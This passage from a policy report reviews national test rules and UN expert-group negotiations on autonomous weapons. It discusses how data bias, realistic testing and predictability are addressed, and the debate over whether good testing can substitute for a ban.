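SIPRI leaves several other questions open. States disagree about what due diligence requires. It is unclear how certain an army must be when AI helps to verify a target, and whether it must verify the target in several rounds, with deliberate checks for bias. It is also unclear which measures against bias the law requires and which are only good practice. SIPRI asks states to publish their interpretations. Until they do, an army can conclude from SIPRI's argument that ignoring a known bias is legally risky, but can't derive a testing programme from that argument.

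### What the test rules ask for

National test rules are more specific than the treaties. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 sets the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Its 2023 version requires tests in realistic settings to show that a weapon works as expected, including against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. After changes to the weapon, testers must check that its safety features still work. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive their review if there is an urgent military need.

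The directive leaves most of the details about data to the Pentagon's 2024 manual and 2025 guidebook, discussed in earlier sections. The manual and guidebook together cover much more of the problem than the directive does.

The United Kingdom's JSP 936, published in November 2024, turns the Ministry of Defence's AI principles into instructions for its staff. Under those principles, the people responsible for a system have to reduce the risk of unexpected bias when they introduce the system and when it learns, changes or moves to a new use. They also have to keep testing its reliability, particularly in new contexts. These requirements address use in a new theatre more directly than the December draft does.

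| | Data | Conditions | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Few details | Realistic settings and adapting opponents | Test again after changes to the weapon |
| Pentagon manual and guidebook (2024, 2025) | Independent, representative test data with some unfamiliar cases | Complete system with typical users | Keep measuring after fielding |
| UK principles behind JSP 936 | Reduce unexpected bias | Perform as expected in the intended use | Keep testing, including in new contexts |
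| GGE on LAWS draft (December 2025) | Prevent and reduce bias in datasets | Realistic simulations of operational environments | Legal check after significant modifications |

An army could satisfy most of these rules with a weak test. A "realistic" test might use a snowy wood with hidden vehicles or a dry training range with actors, and what counts as "representative" depends on which war the planners expect. None of the rules sets a minimum accuracy or lists conditions that every programme must cover. Fixed numbers would make little sense for equipment as different as a ship's gun and a small drone, but without them the result depends heavily on how competent and independent the testers are.

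In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a staff cut from 94 people to 46 at the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, the main independent military test office in the United States. He also ended the office's contractor support. He argued that the office was doing redundant work. The armed services run most trials themselves, so the number of trials won't necessarily fall by half. But the office approves test plans for major programmes and reports to Congress, and it now has fewer people to question plans that leave out conditions such as snow. The 2027 budget request also points to a smaller office.

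### The UN text

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The group decides by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, its task was to write elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

The December 2025 draft recommended that states test and evaluate weapons, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". It also recommended measures against automation bias and unintended bias, "including bias in data sets". It said states "should" take these steps, which it presented as additions to their legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots wanted to make the measures the basis of legal rules.

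By July 2026 the text on testing had become more demanding. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes provisions for testing in "realistic and variable" environments and for making target identification adequately predictable and reliable. Adding "variable" matters because a single realistic exercise in June can still leave out winter conditions. The ICRC urged states to keep these provisions, and Human Rights Watch (2026) made a similar request about bias and predictability.

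On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he acknowledged that some delegations did not accept certain terms, apparently including predictability, as agreed legal language, and he tried to clarify those terms. Armenia's delegate welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability and bias.

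The states adopted a final version by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), that version no longer contained references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design or development. Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening of the text to Russia, the United States and other states that insisted on changes. Its list of deletions does not include the provisions on testing or bias, which suggests that some version of them survived.

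Removing predictability from the text matters even if testing remains. The ICRC had paired the predictability requirement with a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. Commanders still have to anticipate what an attack will do, but the text no longer mentions the property that would make this possible, and they can't make a munition predictable after it arrives.

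The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the September text is not binding. The convention's members met in November to decide what to do with it. According to Anews, they agreed to two more years of work, in which the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form in 2028. The instrument could become a binding protocol to the convention, but the members have not committed to that.

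The result fell short of what most supporters of new rules wanted. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument, and in November Stop Killer Robots put the number above 95. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's call for negotiations on an instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the approach. Any one of them could have blocked it under consensus rules.

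Any recommendations the experts make in 2028 may not cover much of the software discussed here, because they will concern autonomous weapons. A tool that recommends a target and leaves the attack to an officer falls outside that scope, even if the officer approves the recommendations very quickly.

### Is good testing enough?

Stop Killer Robots argues that realistic simulations can indicate how "simpler, deterministic" autonomous weapons will behave, but can't reliably test more complex ones. It also argues that developers can reduce bias but not eliminate it. It therefore wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly to rule out biased automated killing.

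The objection about simulation is strong, but whether a system is deterministic doesn't quite determine how hard it is to test. A trained detector with fixed parameters is deterministic in the sense that it normally gives the same answer for the same picture. It is still hard to test because it can be given far more pictures than anyone can try, and small differences between them can matter. A program with random elements could be easier to test if its task were simple enough. The objection is also weaker against a test programme that combines simulation with live trials in several places.

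The ICRC favours prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. It would restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time, which poses the same problem as the temporary command centre described earlier. A ban on unpredictable weapons would need a test of predictability. If a weapon counted as unpredictable whenever it could fail, the ban would cover every complex weapon. If it had to be unpredictable in the expected conditions, states would again argue about which conditions to expect.

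The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the United States regards human judgement and control as useful for complying with the law but not as existing legal requirements. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC believe that the law already implicitly requires them. Other states hold that existing law is sufficient and that the expert group should clarify how it applies. Türkiye has stated that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

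There is a reasonable case for relying on existing law. It already prohibits indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so an army can't excuse one by blaming its training data. Test methods also change faster than treaties, and engineers can revise a manual in months. But national rules protect civilians only as well as the state applies them. A government can waive a review, shrink its test office or keep a poor result secret, and civilians in another country have no practical way to object.

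Supporters of autonomous weapons also point out that people are biased. UNIDIR cites the argument that a machine could decide less emotionally and more fairly than a frightened soldier. It accepts that adding a human isn't a complete safeguard, but notes that people are often better at understanding context and using common sense. People and machines also make different patterns of error. If 100 analysts look at an unusual tractor, some may call it a tank and others won't. If 100 munitions run the same detector on the tractor from the same angle, they will all make the same mistake. The detector could therefore have a lower average error rate than the analysts and still cause a larger disaster when it fails.

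### Evidence that could settle it

Some of this disagreement is factual. Before fielding a system, an army could record the error rate it expects in each condition, based on its tests, then compare that rate with confirmed results from the field. If it expects 5 per cent in snow, 200 independent cases should produce about 10 errors, though anything from 4 to 16 could plausibly be chance. Forty errors would show that the test had failed. Accurate predictions across many systems and several new theatres would make the case for relying on good testing much stronger. If predictions repeatedly failed even in conditions the tests had included, that would support tighter limits or a ban.

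To compare the software with human analysts, testers would also have to give both the same images, time and information, and report serious errors separately from harmless ones. The Maven team had no such baseline. Comparing analysts working alone with analysts using the software would show whether human review catches the software's mistakes or mostly repeats them.

States could also disclose how often weapons reviews lead to restrictions, further tests or rejection because of gaps in the data. Frequent restrictions would suggest that reviewers look closely at data, but infrequent ones could mean either that developers fix problems before the review or that reviewers miss them. Publishing a few anonymised reviews would help to distinguish between these explanations.

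Someone who believes that a machine should never select a person to kill will favor a ban on targeting people even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. But whether tests can support the use of a munition against tanks in an empty, snowy field is mostly an empirical question, and armies could collect the evidence, though outsiders may not see it. The December draft only encouraged states to exchange review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy, and Türkiye put on record that nothing in the final report should require it to share training data.
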